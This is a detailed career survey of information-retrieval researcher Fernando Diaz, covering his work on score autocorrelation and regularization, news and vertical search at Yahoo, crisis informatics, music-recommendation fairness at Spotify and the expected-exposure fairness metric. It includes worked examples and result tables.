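# Fernando Diaz's career in search, recommendation and AI evaluation

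## Doctoral research at UMass Amherst

Fernando Diaz is a computer scientist who studies how to build and evaluate search engines, language models and recommender systems (software that chooses items, such as songs, for a user who has not typed a query). He is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute (LTI), according to his Knight First Amendment Institute profile. He is also an affiliate member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, whose profile of him lists him as a research scientist at Google Pittsburgh.

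Diaz's main field is information retrieval, the study of finding and ranking the items in a collection that answer a person's query, usually a few typed words. A search system computes a retrieval score for each document and ranks the documents by score. To evaluate the ranking, researchers need relevance judgments, which are human labels indicating whether a document answers a given query.

Diaz's doctoral experiments mostly measure quality by average precision. For each relevant document in a ranking, one calculates what share of the documents down to and including it are relevant. Average precision is the sum of those shares divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection. If a query has two relevant documents, ranked 1 and 3, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision averages this over many queries to give a single figure for a system.

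Judging documents by hand is slow, so researchers share their judgments. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) provides test collections of documents, queries and relevance judgments, and research teams run their systems on these collections. TREC also keeps the rankings that teams submit, and Diaz used that archive heavily.

### From Michigan to Massachusetts

Diaz took degrees in computer science and political science at the University of Michigan, according to IVADO's *Fernando Diaz* biography. Diaz (2026) dates the computer science degree to 1998 in his curriculum vitae, which is the only source for most of what followed. From May 1999 to August 2000 he worked in Ann Arbor for Bell & Howell Information and Learning, which became ProQuest. He built retrieval methods into a production search system for digital text and scanned documents, and evaluated their performance statistically.

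Diaz arrived at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 2000. His first project there, with Victor Lesser and Beverly Woolf, applied retrieval techniques to a distributed educational system. After a summer at Sony's computer science laboratory in Tokyo, he began working with James Allan, who became his adviser. He received a master's degree in 2004 and finished his doctorate in 2008.

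Diaz did this work at the Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval, a research group in the computer science department. In the acknowledgments to his dissertation, *Autocorrelation and Regularization of Query-Based Information Retrieval Scores*, Diaz (2008) writes that Allan gave him freedom to make mistakes and pushed him for answers where he "had only speculation". W. Bruce Croft, a committee member, introduced him to the field's mathematics, its experimental standards and old papers that nobody had digitized. Sridhar Mahadevan, also on the committee, led seminars on spectral graph theory, the study of networks through matrices, and the dissertation draws many of its methods from them. John Staudenmayer was the fourth member.

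Alongside his thesis, Diaz collaborated with Rosie Jones and Donald Metzler. In the second half of 2003 he was an intern at Overture Research, which soon became part of Yahoo. There he and Jones developed tools for sorting search queries into temporal categories. They published a paper in 2004 on using the timing of retrieved documents to predict how well a search had gone, and a longer journal article in 2007. With Metzler, who was also in the Amherst group, he wrote a 2006 paper on improving a query using large outside collections and a 2007 paper on matching documents across languages. He left the work with Metzler out of his dissertation, although he used a retrieval model by Metzler and Croft as a test case there.

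### Predicting quality without judgments

The dissertation starts from Nick Jardine and C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1971 cluster hypothesis that closely related documents tend to be relevant to the same request. Diaz illustrates it with the query "dog" and four short texts. One is about dogs, one is about cats but mentions dogs in passing, and two are about dogs but use only "canine" or the Latin species name. A system that counts occurrences of the query word might score them 3, 1, 0 and 0. The three texts about dogs get very different scores, which suggests a problem with the scoring. Scores of 3, 0, 2.5 and 2.5 would fit the hypothesis much better.

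Earlier tests of the hypothesis needed human relevance judgments. In 1985, Ellen Voorhees proposed finding each relevant document's nearest neighbors (the documents most similar to it) and counting how many were also relevant. Diaz kept the neighbors but replaced those judgments with the system's own scores, testing whether similar documents receive similar scores.

Statisticians who work with maps call this property spatial autocorrelation. Diaz (2007), in *Performance Prediction Using Spatial Autocorrelation*, explains it by comparing temperature with coin tosses. The temperature in one place reveals a good deal about the temperature next door, while the result of a coin toss in one place reveals nothing about a toss nearby. For documents, the calculation runs as follows:

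1. Take the top documents for a query and shift and rescale their scores to have mean zero and unit variance. Call the list of scores y.
2. Compare the documents' words, and link each document to its nearest neighbors (five in the 2007 paper).
3. Replace each score with a weighted average of the neighbors' scores. Call the new list ỹ.
4. Compute the autocorrelation, (y · ỹ) / (‖y‖ ‖ỹ‖), which is in effect the correlation between the two lists.

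A high value means the scores are locally consistent, and Diaz hypothesized that consistent scores go with good rankings. He first tested this measure against two existing predictors on a single type of search system. Clarity compares the vocabulary of the retrieved documents with that of the whole collection, on the theory that a good result list has distinctive language. Ranking robustness, by Yun Zhou and Croft, corrupts the retrieved documents and measures how much the ranking changes. Diaz ordered the queries by each predictor and by true average precision, then measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

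| TREC collection | Clarity | Ranking robustness | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 4 | 0.353 | 0.548 | 0.513 |
| TREC 5 | 0.311 | 0.329 | 0.357 |
| Robust 2004 | 0.418 | 0.398 | 0.373 |
| Terabyte 2004 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.454 |
| Terabyte 2005 | 0.171 | 0.208 | 0.383 |

Autocorrelation clearly wins on the two Terabyte collections, which hold about 25 million web pages. A τ of 0.454 means that, ties aside, the predictor puts roughly 73 of every 100 pairs of queries in the right order. Results on the older collections are mixed. In Diaz's own figures for Robust 2004, Clarity comes first and autocorrelation last, which contradicts his statement that Clarity "consistently underperforms" his measure.

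Combining the predictors helped on some collections. On TREC 4, robustness alone explained 36% of the variation in average precision and autocorrelation alone explained 42%, while the two together explained 56% (adjusted for the number of predictors). On Terabyte 2004, autocorrelation alone explained 29%, and adding the other two predictors did not help.

In a second, much broader experiment, Diaz ran the measure on 16 sets of TREC submissions in English, Spanish and Chinese. He could apply it to rankings from systems he had never seen because it uses only scores and documents. For 15 of the sets, he could compare it with a version of Clarity adapted to arbitrary systems. Autocorrelation did better on 14 and was almost level on TREC 6 (0.227 against 0.230). Its τ values ranged from 0.181 to 0.461, so the measure is informative but far from able to replace human judges. The lowest value came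 from a task of finding people and other entities, where the links between items recorded only that their names occurred in the same documents.

When several systems have answered the same query, a simpler method is to average their scores and check how closely a given system agrees with the average. This beat autocorrelation on 15 of the 16 sets. Diaz therefore recommends autocorrelation when only one ranking exists, for example when a search engine must decide immediately whether a query needs more intensive processing. He also names tasks for which autocorrelation makes no sense. A system designed to avoid redundant results should give similar documents different scores, and in question answering it is unclear what a link between two candidate answers would mean.

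### Improving a ranking by smoothing its scores

If good rankings have consistent scores, making the scores more consistent might improve a ranking. A correlation alone does not establish that, so Diaz tested it by changing the scores, a method he called score regularization. He had introduced the method before the predictor, in the conference paper *Regularizing Ad Hoc Retrieval Scores* (Diaz, 2005), using mathematics from recent work in machine learning. He also presented it to machine learning researchers at Amherst. In the abstract of that talk, *Regularizing Ad Hoc Information Retrieval Scores*, he complains that their field had neglected this kind of search, even though it is one of the best-known problems in classifying text.

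The method looks for a new list of scores, f, that strikes a compromise between two aims. Similar documents should have similar scores, and no score should move too far from the original. In the dissertation, Diaz writes this as a quantity to minimize:

Q(f, y) = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² + μ Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the original score of document i, fᵢ is its new score, and Wᵢⱼ is the similarity between documents i and j, set to zero unless one is among the other's nearest neighbors. The first sum is large when similar documents have very different new scores. The second is large when the new scores differ greatly from the original ones, and μ sets its weight. Without the second sum, the best solution would be to give every document the same score, which would be useless for ranking.

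A small example, invented for illustration, shows the effect. Documents A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and only A and B are similar. Nothing pulls on C, so it stays at 0.3. For A and B, one minimizes

(a − b)² + (a − 0.9)² + (b − 0.3)²

(The full formula counts each pair twice, so this corresponds to μ = 2.) Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 0.9 and 2b − a = 0.3, so a = 0.7 and b = 0.5. B and C started with the same score, and B now ranks higher only because it resembles a document that scored well.

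The same principle applies to a thousand documents, with the new scores found by solving one large system of linear equations. An equivalent procedure repeatedly mixes each document's original score with the current scores of its neighbors until the scores stabilize. In his experiments, Diaz also adjusted the similarities so that documents with many close neighbors did not dominate. The unadjusted version did clearly worse. The method works on the output of any search system, without access to its inner workings.

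The main experiments used two sets of news articles from TREC: trec12, with about 742,000 documents and 150 queries, and robust, with about 473,000 documents and 250 queries, many chosen because systems do badly on them. Diaz regularized the top 1,000 results of four systems. Okapi weights the words that the query and document share. Query likelihood estimates how likely the document's language is to produce the query. The Markov random field model, by Metzler and Croft, also scores documents higher when query words occur close together. Relevance models run the search once, add words from the top results to the query and search again. The table gives mean average precision before and after regularization.

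| System | trec12 | robust |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi | 0.2600 → 0.2834 | 0.2652 → 0.2826 |
| Query likelihood | 0.2506 → 0.2800 | 0.2649 → 0.2955 |
| Markov random field | 0.2603 → 0.2874 | 0.2769 → 0.3030 |
| Relevance models | 0.3154 → 0.3252 | 0.2961 → 0.3058 |

All eight gains are statistically significant. They are around 10% for query likelihood and the Markov random field, somewhat less for Okapi, and about 3% for relevance models. In the 2005 experiments, Diaz had found no gain for relevance models on the robust queries (0.2626 before, 0.2625 after).

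Diaz's dissertation explains this by showing algebraically that searching again with words from the top results amounts to a single round of the same smoothing, because a document that shares vocabulary with high-scoring documents moves up. Relevance models therefore already provide part of the benefit. This may be the most useful theoretical result in the thesis, because it helps explain why a long-established technique works.

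Diaz also compared regularization with older methods that sort documents into clusters before or during the search. On a collection of Associated Press articles, three of these methods scored between 0.2153 and 0.2161, slightly below plain query likelihood at 0.2179. A fourth, which adds words from a document's cluster to the document, scored 0.2326, and regularization scored 0.2562. On Wall Street Journal articles, the fourth method scored 0.3006 and regularization 0.3141. The comparison is inexact because Diaz copied the competing figures from earlier publications and ran his own method on a baseline that was similar but not identical to theirs.

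### Where the method adds little

The gains are mostly in the middle of the ranking. With query likelihood on the robust queries, precision at the point where a searcher has found 40% of the relevant documents rose from 0.284 to 0.341, while precision at the very top fell from 0.752 to 0.735. Diaz concludes that web search, where people look at a handful of results, would benefit only marginally. Legal and medical searchers, who need to find nearly everything, have more to gain.

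Too much smoothing flattens the scores and can make a ranking worse than the original. When Diaz applied the method to the archived TREC submissions, most improved but a handful got worse, and the worst of these had oddly distributed scores that his rescaling step handled badly. The method also depends on a meaningful measure of similarity, which Diaz notes is harder to find for single sentences than for whole documents and calls an open question for images.

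Giving similar documents consistent scores does not help when the top results are irrelevant documents that resemble each other and all score well. For these cases, Diaz let the user mark some results as relevant or irrelevant, then spread those judgments to similar documents. Regularization improved the rankings in this setting too, and the improvement grew with the number of documents the user marked.

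He also tried spreading scores across languages, using an English query, a Chinese collection and a small set of documents available in both. This scored 0.2064 overall against 0.2027 for an existing method, a difference that could be due to chance, but the share of relevant documents among the first ten rose from 32% to 40%.

Diaz describes some of the techniques as "admittedly intended to obsolesce", because he wanted designers to build consistency into search systems from the start. The scores in such a system would already agree, leaving nothing for autocorrelation to detect or regularization to correct.

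## Search research at Yahoo and Microsoft in New York

After leaving Amherst in August 2007, Diaz spent the rest of the year as a visiting fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, in a program on the mathematics of search engines. In January 2008 he joined Yahoo! Research in New York as a senior research scientist. He stayed until March 2012, then joined Microsoft Research, also in New York, that May. The dates come from Diaz's curriculum vitae.

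His dissertation was about ranking documents within one collection. Yahoo had many collections, and much of his work there was on combining their results on one page.

### Deciding when to show news

A vertical is a specialized search service, such as news or images, whose results can appear in a general results page. The Korean search engine Naver began blending multimedia answers into its default results in 2000, and Google introduced "universal search" in 2007, according to Arguello, Diaz and Shokouhi's conference tutorial *Integrating and Ranking Aggregated Content on the Web* (2012). A search engine that blends in vertical results has to decide which verticals to include, if any, and where to put them.

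Earlier research on searching several collections at once, known as federated search, was only partly useful here. Arguello (2016) explains in his survey *Aggregated Search* that this research mostly assumed collections of text and ranked them by how likely they were to hold relevant documents. A web search engine also has to handle verticals such as images, maps and calculators, and for some queries it should show none of them. But the same company usually runs both the search engine and the verticals, so it can study what people search for and click on in each vertical.

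News is difficult because the right decision changes with time. Arguello's example is the query "boston". On most days, few people who type it want news, but after a major event in the city, many do. A system that looks only at the words cannot tell these cases apart. *Use of Query Similarity for Improving Presentation of News Verticals*, by Louis, Crestan, Diaz and colleagues, uses "election results" as its example.

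Diaz took up this problem in *Integration of news content into web results* (2009), which won the best paper award at that year's ACM conference on Web Search and Data Mining. His system estimates the probability that news is relevant to a query at a given moment. It monitors the news collection for developing topics and the volume of queries for signs of interest in them. It also uses clicks to correct its mistakes quickly. The paper defines several measures based on clicks that let engineers monitor and tune the system without paying people to label queries.

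Arguello sets out how the clicks change the estimate. A statistical model first gives a probability π that news is relevant to the query. The system then counts clicks on the news results, C, and skips, S. A skip occurs when the user ignores the news and clicks on something lower down the page. Instead of using π directly, the system draws a random number p from a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve over the values between 0 and 1:

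p ~ Beta(μπ + C, μ(1 − π) + S)

It shows news if p is above a threshold, such as 0.5. The average value of p is

(C + μπ) / (C + S + μ)

The parameter μ sets the weight of the original prediction, which counts the same as μ earlier displays of the news with a click-through rate of π. As real clicks and skips accumulate, they outweigh the prediction, and the average approaches the observed click-through rate, C / (C + S).

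Diaz's method uses a random draw because a search engine can learn from clicks on news only when it shows news. If it never showed news for "boston", it could not detect when people started to want it. A simpler method is to make a random decision in a fixed proportion of searches, however much the system has learned, whereas Diaz's method experiments less as evidence accumulates.

The table gives the share of searches for which the system would show news in an invented case with π = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.5.

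| Feedback so far | μ = 4 | μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1% |
| 6 clicks, 2 skips | 73% | 12% |
| 30 clicks, 10 skips | over 99% | 90% |

With μ = 4, the system detects a news event quickly but shows unwanted news in about one search in eight before it has any feedback. With μ = 20, it almost never makes that mistake but takes much longer to detect an event. How far back the system counts also matters for a news vertical, because old clicks keep the average high after the event is over. After 30 clicks and 10 skips, with μ = 4, it would take another 19 skips to bring the average below 0.5.

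Most queries are too rare to have many clicks of their own. Diaz's solution was to borrow clicks from similar queries, since people who type "u.s. presidential elections" and "american presidential elections" presumably want the same thing. Comparing the words of the queries would miss many such pairs, so he compared the documents they retrieve, using the relevance models from his dissertation. Each relevance model assigns a probability to every word, and the similarity of queries q and r is

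sim(q, r) = Σ_w √( P(w | q) P(w | r) )

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no words in common. A query's click-through rate can then be estimated as the average of the rates for similar queries, weighted by similarity. Suppose a new query has two similar queries, one with similarity 0.9 and a click-through rate of 60%, and the other with similarity 0.3 and a rate of 10%. Its estimated rate is (0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 10) / 1.2, or 47.5%. This method is very close to the smoothing in Diaz's dissertation, with queries in place of documents and click-through rates in place of retrieval scores.

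Clicks are more informative for some verticals than for others. People can read a weather forecast or the answer to a calculation on the results page without clicking. This is less of a problem for news, because a headline rarely contains the whole story. Arguello and colleagues cite a study in which users favored video results regardless of their relevance or position.

With Rosie Jones, his collaborator from Overture, and Ahmed Hassan Awadallah, an intern, Diaz also studied whether geographic clues could help identify searches for news, in *A Case Study of Using Geographic Cues to Predict Query News Intent* (2009). The same year, he and Jaime Arguello published a paper on adjusting predictions for verticals in response to user feedback. Yahoo patented the general approach in *System for integrating content from external corpora into primary search engine results* (2012), in which Diaz describes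 combining data collected in advance with user feedback to estimate how relevant each vertical is to a query.

### Choosing among 18 verticals

Arguello was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon's LTI, advised by Jamie Callan, a specialist in federated search. His student *Curriculum Vitae* lists two internships at Yahoo's Montreal laboratory, in summer 2008 and fall 2009. Diaz lists him as an intern in 2009 and 2010, but Arguello's dates fit better with their first publications, which appeared in July 2009.

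The first internship led to "Sources of Evidence for Vertical Selection", by Arguello, Diaz, Callan and Jean-François Crespo of Yahoo. It won the best paper award at the 2009 conference of SIGIR, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on information retrieval. Diaz had already won another best paper award that year.

The study covered 18 verticals and about 25,000 queries randomly sampled from web traffic, with relevance judgments for each vertical. The system used three kinds of evidence to choose verticals before querying any of them, since querying all 18 every time would be impractical.

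The query itself often contains clues. In the examples that Arguello and colleagues give, "obama news" suggests the news vertical, a stock symbol suggests finance, and a street address suggests maps. The query's subject can also help. A system can identify it by searching a collection of documents already sorted into categories and seeing which categories dominate the top results. For "lyon attractions", this method suggests travel.

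Query logs record what people have typed directly into a vertical, such as image search. One can estimate from these logs how often each word occurs in searches there. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a new query measures how much it resembles the vertical's usual searches.

The third kind of evidence is the content of the verticals. ReDDE, a method Callan had developed with Luo Si, samples documents from each vertical, pools the samples and runs the query on the pool. Each document near the top of the results then counts in proportion to the size of its vertical, so if the sample contains 1,000 documents from a vertical of a million, each one counts as 1,000. The vertical with the highest total probably has the most relevant material.

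The team trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each vertical because the same clue can favor one vertical and count against another. For example, a query about travel is a good reason to show the travel vertical and a reason not to show the autos vertical. Their baseline used only the query logs, showing a vertical whenever the query's resemblance to that vertical's past searches exceeded a threshold. Arguello reports that combining the evidence worked better. It also works for verticals such as weather, which have no search box and therefore no query log.

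To see which features mattered, the researchers removed them one type at a time. Higher scores are better.

| Features | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.583 | |
| Without geographical features | 0.577 | −1.01% |
| Without ReDDE | 0.568 | −2.60% |
| Without a softer version of ReDDE | 0.567 | −2.67% |
| Without the query's subject category | 0.552 | −5.33% |

The subject category was the most useful type of feature, but no single type was indispensable. The two versions of ReDDE probably overlap, so removing only one may understate the value of looking at the verticals' content.

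Results varied far more between verticals. The system scored 0.842 for travel, 0.788 for health and 0.772 for music, but only 0.483 for images, 0.459 for video and 0.456 for news. It scored zero for maps and the web directory. Arguello and colleagues attribute the good results to the subject categories, which work best for verticals with a clear topic. News, images and video can be about anything. The low score for news also supports the approach of Diaz's earlier paper, because one cannot tell from a query's subject whether it is in the news today.

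The collaboration continued well after the internships. In 2010 Arguello, Diaz and Jean-François Paiement studied how to reuse training data from existing verticals to add a new one without collecting thousands of new judgments. In 2011 Arguello and Diaz worked with Callan on where to place a vertical on the page. They compared two approaches, which Arguello describes in his survey. One used a separate classifier for each vertical and a series of thresholds, so that only a vertical with a very high score could appear above the first web result, but scores from different classifiers may not be comparable. The other learned directly which of two blocks of results should rank higher.

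That year they and their co-authors Callan and Ben Carterette also won the best student paper award at the European Conference on Information Retrieval for a method of evaluating such combined pages. Diaz was an examiner of Arguello's 2011 doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, *Federated Search in Heterogeneous Environments*. Arguello is now a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

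At Yahoo, Diaz also contributed to two 2010 papers on ranking web pages when users want recent information, one of which used data from Twitter. He and Elad Yom-Tov studied how people's need for information about an event depends on their physical and social distance from it, and SIGIR nominated the paper for its 2011 best paper award. His work at Yahoo also included a project with Donald Metzler and Sihem Amer-Yahia on ranking potential partners on dating sites, which led to a paper and a patent.

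### Information during disasters

The slides of the 2012 tutorial, dated May 3, still list Diaz at Yahoo! Labs, so he must have moved to Microsoft around then. He was a senior researcher there until March 2017. He continued to work on web search, for example using cursor movements to predict which result a user would open so that it could be loaded in advance. He also helped start the company's research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI (FATE).

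Much of his new work concerned disasters, when people post large numbers of messages and only some are useful to emergency workers. "Extracting Information Nuggets from Disaster-Related Messages in Social Media", which he wrote with Muhammad Imran, Shady Elbassuoni, Carlos Castillo and Patrick Meier, won the best paper award at the 2013 conference on Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management. In 2014 he, Alexandra Olteanu, Castillo and Sarah Vieweg published CrisisLex, a vocabulary for collecting and filtering messages posted during crises. Another paper that year was about matching requests for help with offers. Diaz also wrote an article on experimental standards for the field, and in 2015 he co-wrote a survey of methods for processing social media messages in emergencies.

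From 2013 he helped organize the Temporal Summarization track at TREC. Systems had to follow a stream of documents about an event, such as a natural disaster, and pick out short updates as it unfolded. An update had to be relevant and add something new, and it counted for less if it came late. This is a harder version of the news problem from Yahoo, because the system has to choose what to show as well as when. Diaz worked on methods for the same task with Kathleen McKeown and Chris Kedzie, who was his intern in 2015. In 2016 he also helped organize a successor, the Real-Time Summarization track.

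### Teaching at New York University

Diaz began teaching at New York University while he was still at Yahoo. In spring 2011, he and Cong Yu taught a seminar for ten students at what is now the Tandon School of Engineering, each giving half the lectures. They taught a summer course at the University of Trento in Italy in 2012. From 2013 to 2016, Diaz was an adjunct professor at NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, where he and Yu taught a graduate course on web search engines to classes of 30 to 50 students.

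In June 2016, after more than eight years in industrial research, Diaz published "Worst Practices for Designing Production Information Access Systems" in *SIGIR Forum*, which he had edited from 2012 to 2014.

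## Fairness research at Microsoft, Spotify and Google

Diaz came to fairness research through his work on ranking. People pay most attention to the top of a results page, so the order of the results affects whose work they find. It also affects how well the results serve each group of users, because groups may want different things from the same query.

Near the end of his time at Microsoft in New York, Diaz began studying these effects with Kate Crawford, who researches the social implications of AI, and Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher. Microsoft Research credits the three with founding the New York FATE group. In his March 2026 CV, Diaz says only that he "co-founded early work" on the subject, which later grew into a larger effort. Neither source gives a founding year, but the work had probably begun by 2016, the year of the first paper he lists with both Crawford and Wallach.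 He left Microsoft in March 2017.

That paper, which they wrote with Sarah Bird and Solon Barocas, is about the ethics of AI systems that experiment on people automatically. At Yahoo, Diaz had built such a system, which sometimes showed news headlines just to see whether people would click. In 2017 he, Wallach and others published an audit of whether search engines satisfy different demographic groups equally well. The first author, Rishabh Mehrotra, had been Diaz's intern the year before.

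### Fairness to artists at Spotify

Diaz was director of research at Spotify in New York from March 2017 to May 2018. In a January version of his CV, Diaz (2026) writes that his team had twenty researchers. In the March version, he writes that it grew from three people in one location to about 25 people in three locations.

Mehrotra also moved to Spotify. *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018) has five authors, including Diaz. It examines a conflict between listeners, who want music they like, and artists, who want a fair chance of reaching them. A streaming service depends on both groups, but a system that considers only listeners may give too little space to less popular artists.

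To measure fairness, the researchers sorted artists by popularity into bins of equal size and gave a set of recommended music a higher score if its artists came from many different bins, according to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021). With ten bins, a playlist with one artist from each would score higher than a playlist of ten artists from the most popular bin. They compared this score with relevance, which measures how well a set matches the listener's tastes, and with satisfaction, which reflects how the listener responds to it.

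They then tested several policies for choosing what to recommend. Two simply picked the most relevant or the fairest set. Another picked the set with the highest value of

β × relevance + (1 − β) × fairness

A fourth policy guaranteed a minimum relevance and otherwise favored fairness. Suppose three playlists have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 and fairness scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.7, the weighted scores are 0.69, 0.705 and 0.72, so the weighted policy picks the third playlist. A policy that requires relevance of at least 0.7 picks the second, the fairer of the two that qualify. The researchers also tried adaptive policies, which change the balance according to how much each listener likes music from across the popularity range.

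Trying every policy on live listeners would have been expensive, so they estimated the results from past data, a method called counterfactual evaluation. In a common version, the service makes some recommendations at random and records the probability of each choice and the listener's response. To evaluate a new policy, researchers keep only the sessions in which it would have made the same choice. If the recommended playlist had a one-in-four chance of appearing, that session counts four times, to make up for the sessions in which the listener got something else.

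Mehrotra and Carterette (2020) give the main results in a set of slides, *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4*, where they call the fairness score "diversity". Diversity losses are relative to the fairest policy, and the other two columns are relative to the most relevant policy.

| Policy | Loss of diversity | Loss of relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
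| Diversity only | 0% | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Weighted (β = 0.7) | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Relevance of at least 0.7 | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Adapted to the listener | 15.0% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

The adaptive policy did best. It kept 85% of the possible diversity, compared with 31% when only relevance counted, and satisfaction rose even though relevance fell by a fifth. The relevance score evidently didn't fully predict what listeners would enjoy, and some presumably liked hearing less familiar artists.

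In their abstract, Mehrotra and colleagues report large gains in fairness "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction". In the table, this holds for the adaptive policy and the one with guaranteed relevance, but the weighted policy reduced satisfaction by a tenth. The satisfaction figures are estimates of immediate responses, so they cannot show whether listeners would stay happy with the service over months.

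The fairness measure is also open to dispute, because it rewards equal representation of the bins although the artists in the top bin have far more listeners. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), a thesis that reuses the measure, proposes an alternative that subtracts each artist group's share of popularity in the data from its share of recommendations. If the stars account for 60% of listening and 70% of recommendations, the deviation is 0.1. By this standard, a system is fair when it reproduces existing popularity, which would do little for an artist whom few people have had the chance to hear.

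Both measures also work with groups of artists, so if two similar artists are in the same bin and the system always recommends the same one, neither measure will register a problem.

### Montreal

Diaz returned to Microsoft in June 2018 to set up a second FATE group, in Montreal. In Microsoft Research's announcement, Jennifer Chayes, who oversaw the labs in Montreal, New York and New England, said the group's subjects included the fairness of data sets and algorithms and the transparency of their output. Diaz planned to combine technical research with other disciplines, and an early recruit, Luke Stark, came from fellowships in sociology at Dartmouth and at a Harvard center for the study of the internet.

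Diaz was also assistant research director of the Montreal lab, where he helped oversee about 25 researchers. He worked with Asia Biega and others on what data minimization would mean for personalized services. Data minimization is the legal principle that an organization should collect only the personal data it needs. With Gabriella Kazai and Alexandra Olteanu, a colleague from his disaster research, he studied when the suggestions that appear as people type a query are problematic. He also began research on music and culture.

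In January 2019 he became an adjunct professor at McGill University, a post he still holds. That December he was one of 34 researchers newly appointed as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the program as part of a $125 million government strategy for AI. The chairs are research grants, and holders keep their jobs elsewhere. The McGill School of Computer Science's *Announcement of New Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2019) lists Diaz as a Microsoft researcher and an adjunct member of the school.

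Canada's three national AI institutes nominate candidates for the chairs, and international reviewers assess them. Diaz's institute was Mila. Each chair comes with five years of funding (Davidson, 2019, *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*), so his would normally have run until about the end of 2024. It is unclear whether he kept the chair after he moved to Pittsburgh in 2023, since his CV gives only the starting year and Mila's profile of him does not mention it.

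Diaz left Microsoft in July 2020 and joined Google Research in Montreal that September as a staff research scientist. Until March 2023, he worked there on evaluating search and recommender systems and on responsible AI. In 2022, he and Andres Ferraro developed a method for comparing two rankings directly, without first reducing each to a single score. In an abstract on his Google publications page, they describe simulating, for each query, several groups of users who may want different things from the ranking.

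### Expected exposure

Diaz developed his most detailed answer to the problem of two similar artists while at Microsoft in Montreal. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) propose a way to measure how fairly a ranking distributes attention in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. His coauthors were Bhaskar Mitra and Biega, also at Microsoft, Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University, and Ben Carterette of Spotify, who had worked with Diaz on evaluating combined results pages.

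An item's exposure is the attention users are expected to give it, based on its rank. Calculating it requires a model of how people read a list. In the paper's simplest model, every user looks at the first item and continues from each item to the next with probability γ. With γ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the first three positions have exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Suppose two songs are equally relevant. In a fixed order, one gets an exposure of 1 and the other 0.5, so a tie in quality becomes a two-to-one difference in attention. If the system flips a coin each time to decide the order, each song gets (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. Diaz and colleagues call a system that produces rankings at random in this way a stochastic ranker. The expected exposure of item d is its average over all possible rankings σ:

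ε_d = Σ_σ π(σ | q) γ^(rank of d in σ)

Here π(σ | q) is the probability that the system shows ranking σ for query q, and ranks start at 0. Diaz and colleagues argue that items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. An ideal system would put all the relevant items first and shuffle them evenly. With m relevant items, each would then have an exposure of

ε* = (1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ))

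For two items and γ = 0.5, this gives 0.75 again. A system's error is the squared distance between its exposures and the ideal ones, which one can split into parts:

‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε · ε* + ‖ε*‖²

The first part, disparity, is large when a few items get most of the attention. The second, relevance, is large when the attention goes to relevant items. The third is the same for every system. The table applies this to an invented collection in which items A and B are relevant and C is not, so the ideal exposures are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25.

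| Ranking | A | B | C | Disparity | Relevance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.313 | 2.375 | 0.125 |
| A and B shuffled, then C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.188 | 2.375 | 0 |
| All three shuffled | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 1.021 | 2.042 | 0.167 |
| Always C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.625 | 0.875 |

An ordinary measure of quality, such as average precision, gives the first two rows the same score because the relevant items are at the top in both, but expected exposure gives them different scores. The table also shows that shuffling A and B improves fairness without reducing relevance, while including C in the shuffle does reduce it. A real system can only estimate which items are relevant, so any shuffling is likely to move some irrelevant ones up.

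### The cost to relevance

To study this drawback, Diaz and colleagues added varying amounts of randomness to existing rankings. They used 440 sets of rankings that teams had submitted to TREC's 2004 Robust track and the output of two recommender systems on MovieLens, a collection of 25 million movie ratings. Diaz had used TREC's archive in the same way in his dissertation.

They compared two ways of randomizing rankings. The first, Plackett-Luce sampling, draws documents one at a time with probabilities proportional to their retrieval scores raised to a power α. If two documents have scores of 4 and 1, the higher-scoring one comes first 50% of the time with α = 0, 80% with α = 1 and 94% with α = 2. The second swaps randomly chosen pairs of documents, regardless of their scores.

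In each case, relevance fell as disparity fell. Both were highest with no randomness. Complete randomness almost eliminated disparity, but it almost eliminated relevance too, because nearly all the documents in a large collection are irrelevant. Between these extremes, Plackett-Luce sampling kept more relevance at every level of disparity, as expected of a method that uses the scores.

The researchers summarized each system by plotting relevance against disparity and taking the area under the curve. When all the systems used the same kind of randomization, a conventional measure computed from the original rankings put them in nearly the same order as this area did (τ = 0.89). The conventional measure could not distinguish the good method of randomizing from the bad one, because it was computed from only one fixed ranking for each query.

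In a second experiment, they trained neural networks on 10,000 web queries to see whether a system could learn to distribute exposure well. The networks had the same design but different training goals. The table gives the area under the curve for expected exposure and for demographic parity (equal exposure for different groups of pages).

| Training goal | Expected exposure | Demographic parity |
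|---|---|---|
| Predict each page's relevance | 0.229 | 0.112 |
| Order pairs of pages correctly | 0.229 | 0.108 |
| Expected exposure | 0.238 | 0.141 |
| Demographic parity | | 0.178 |

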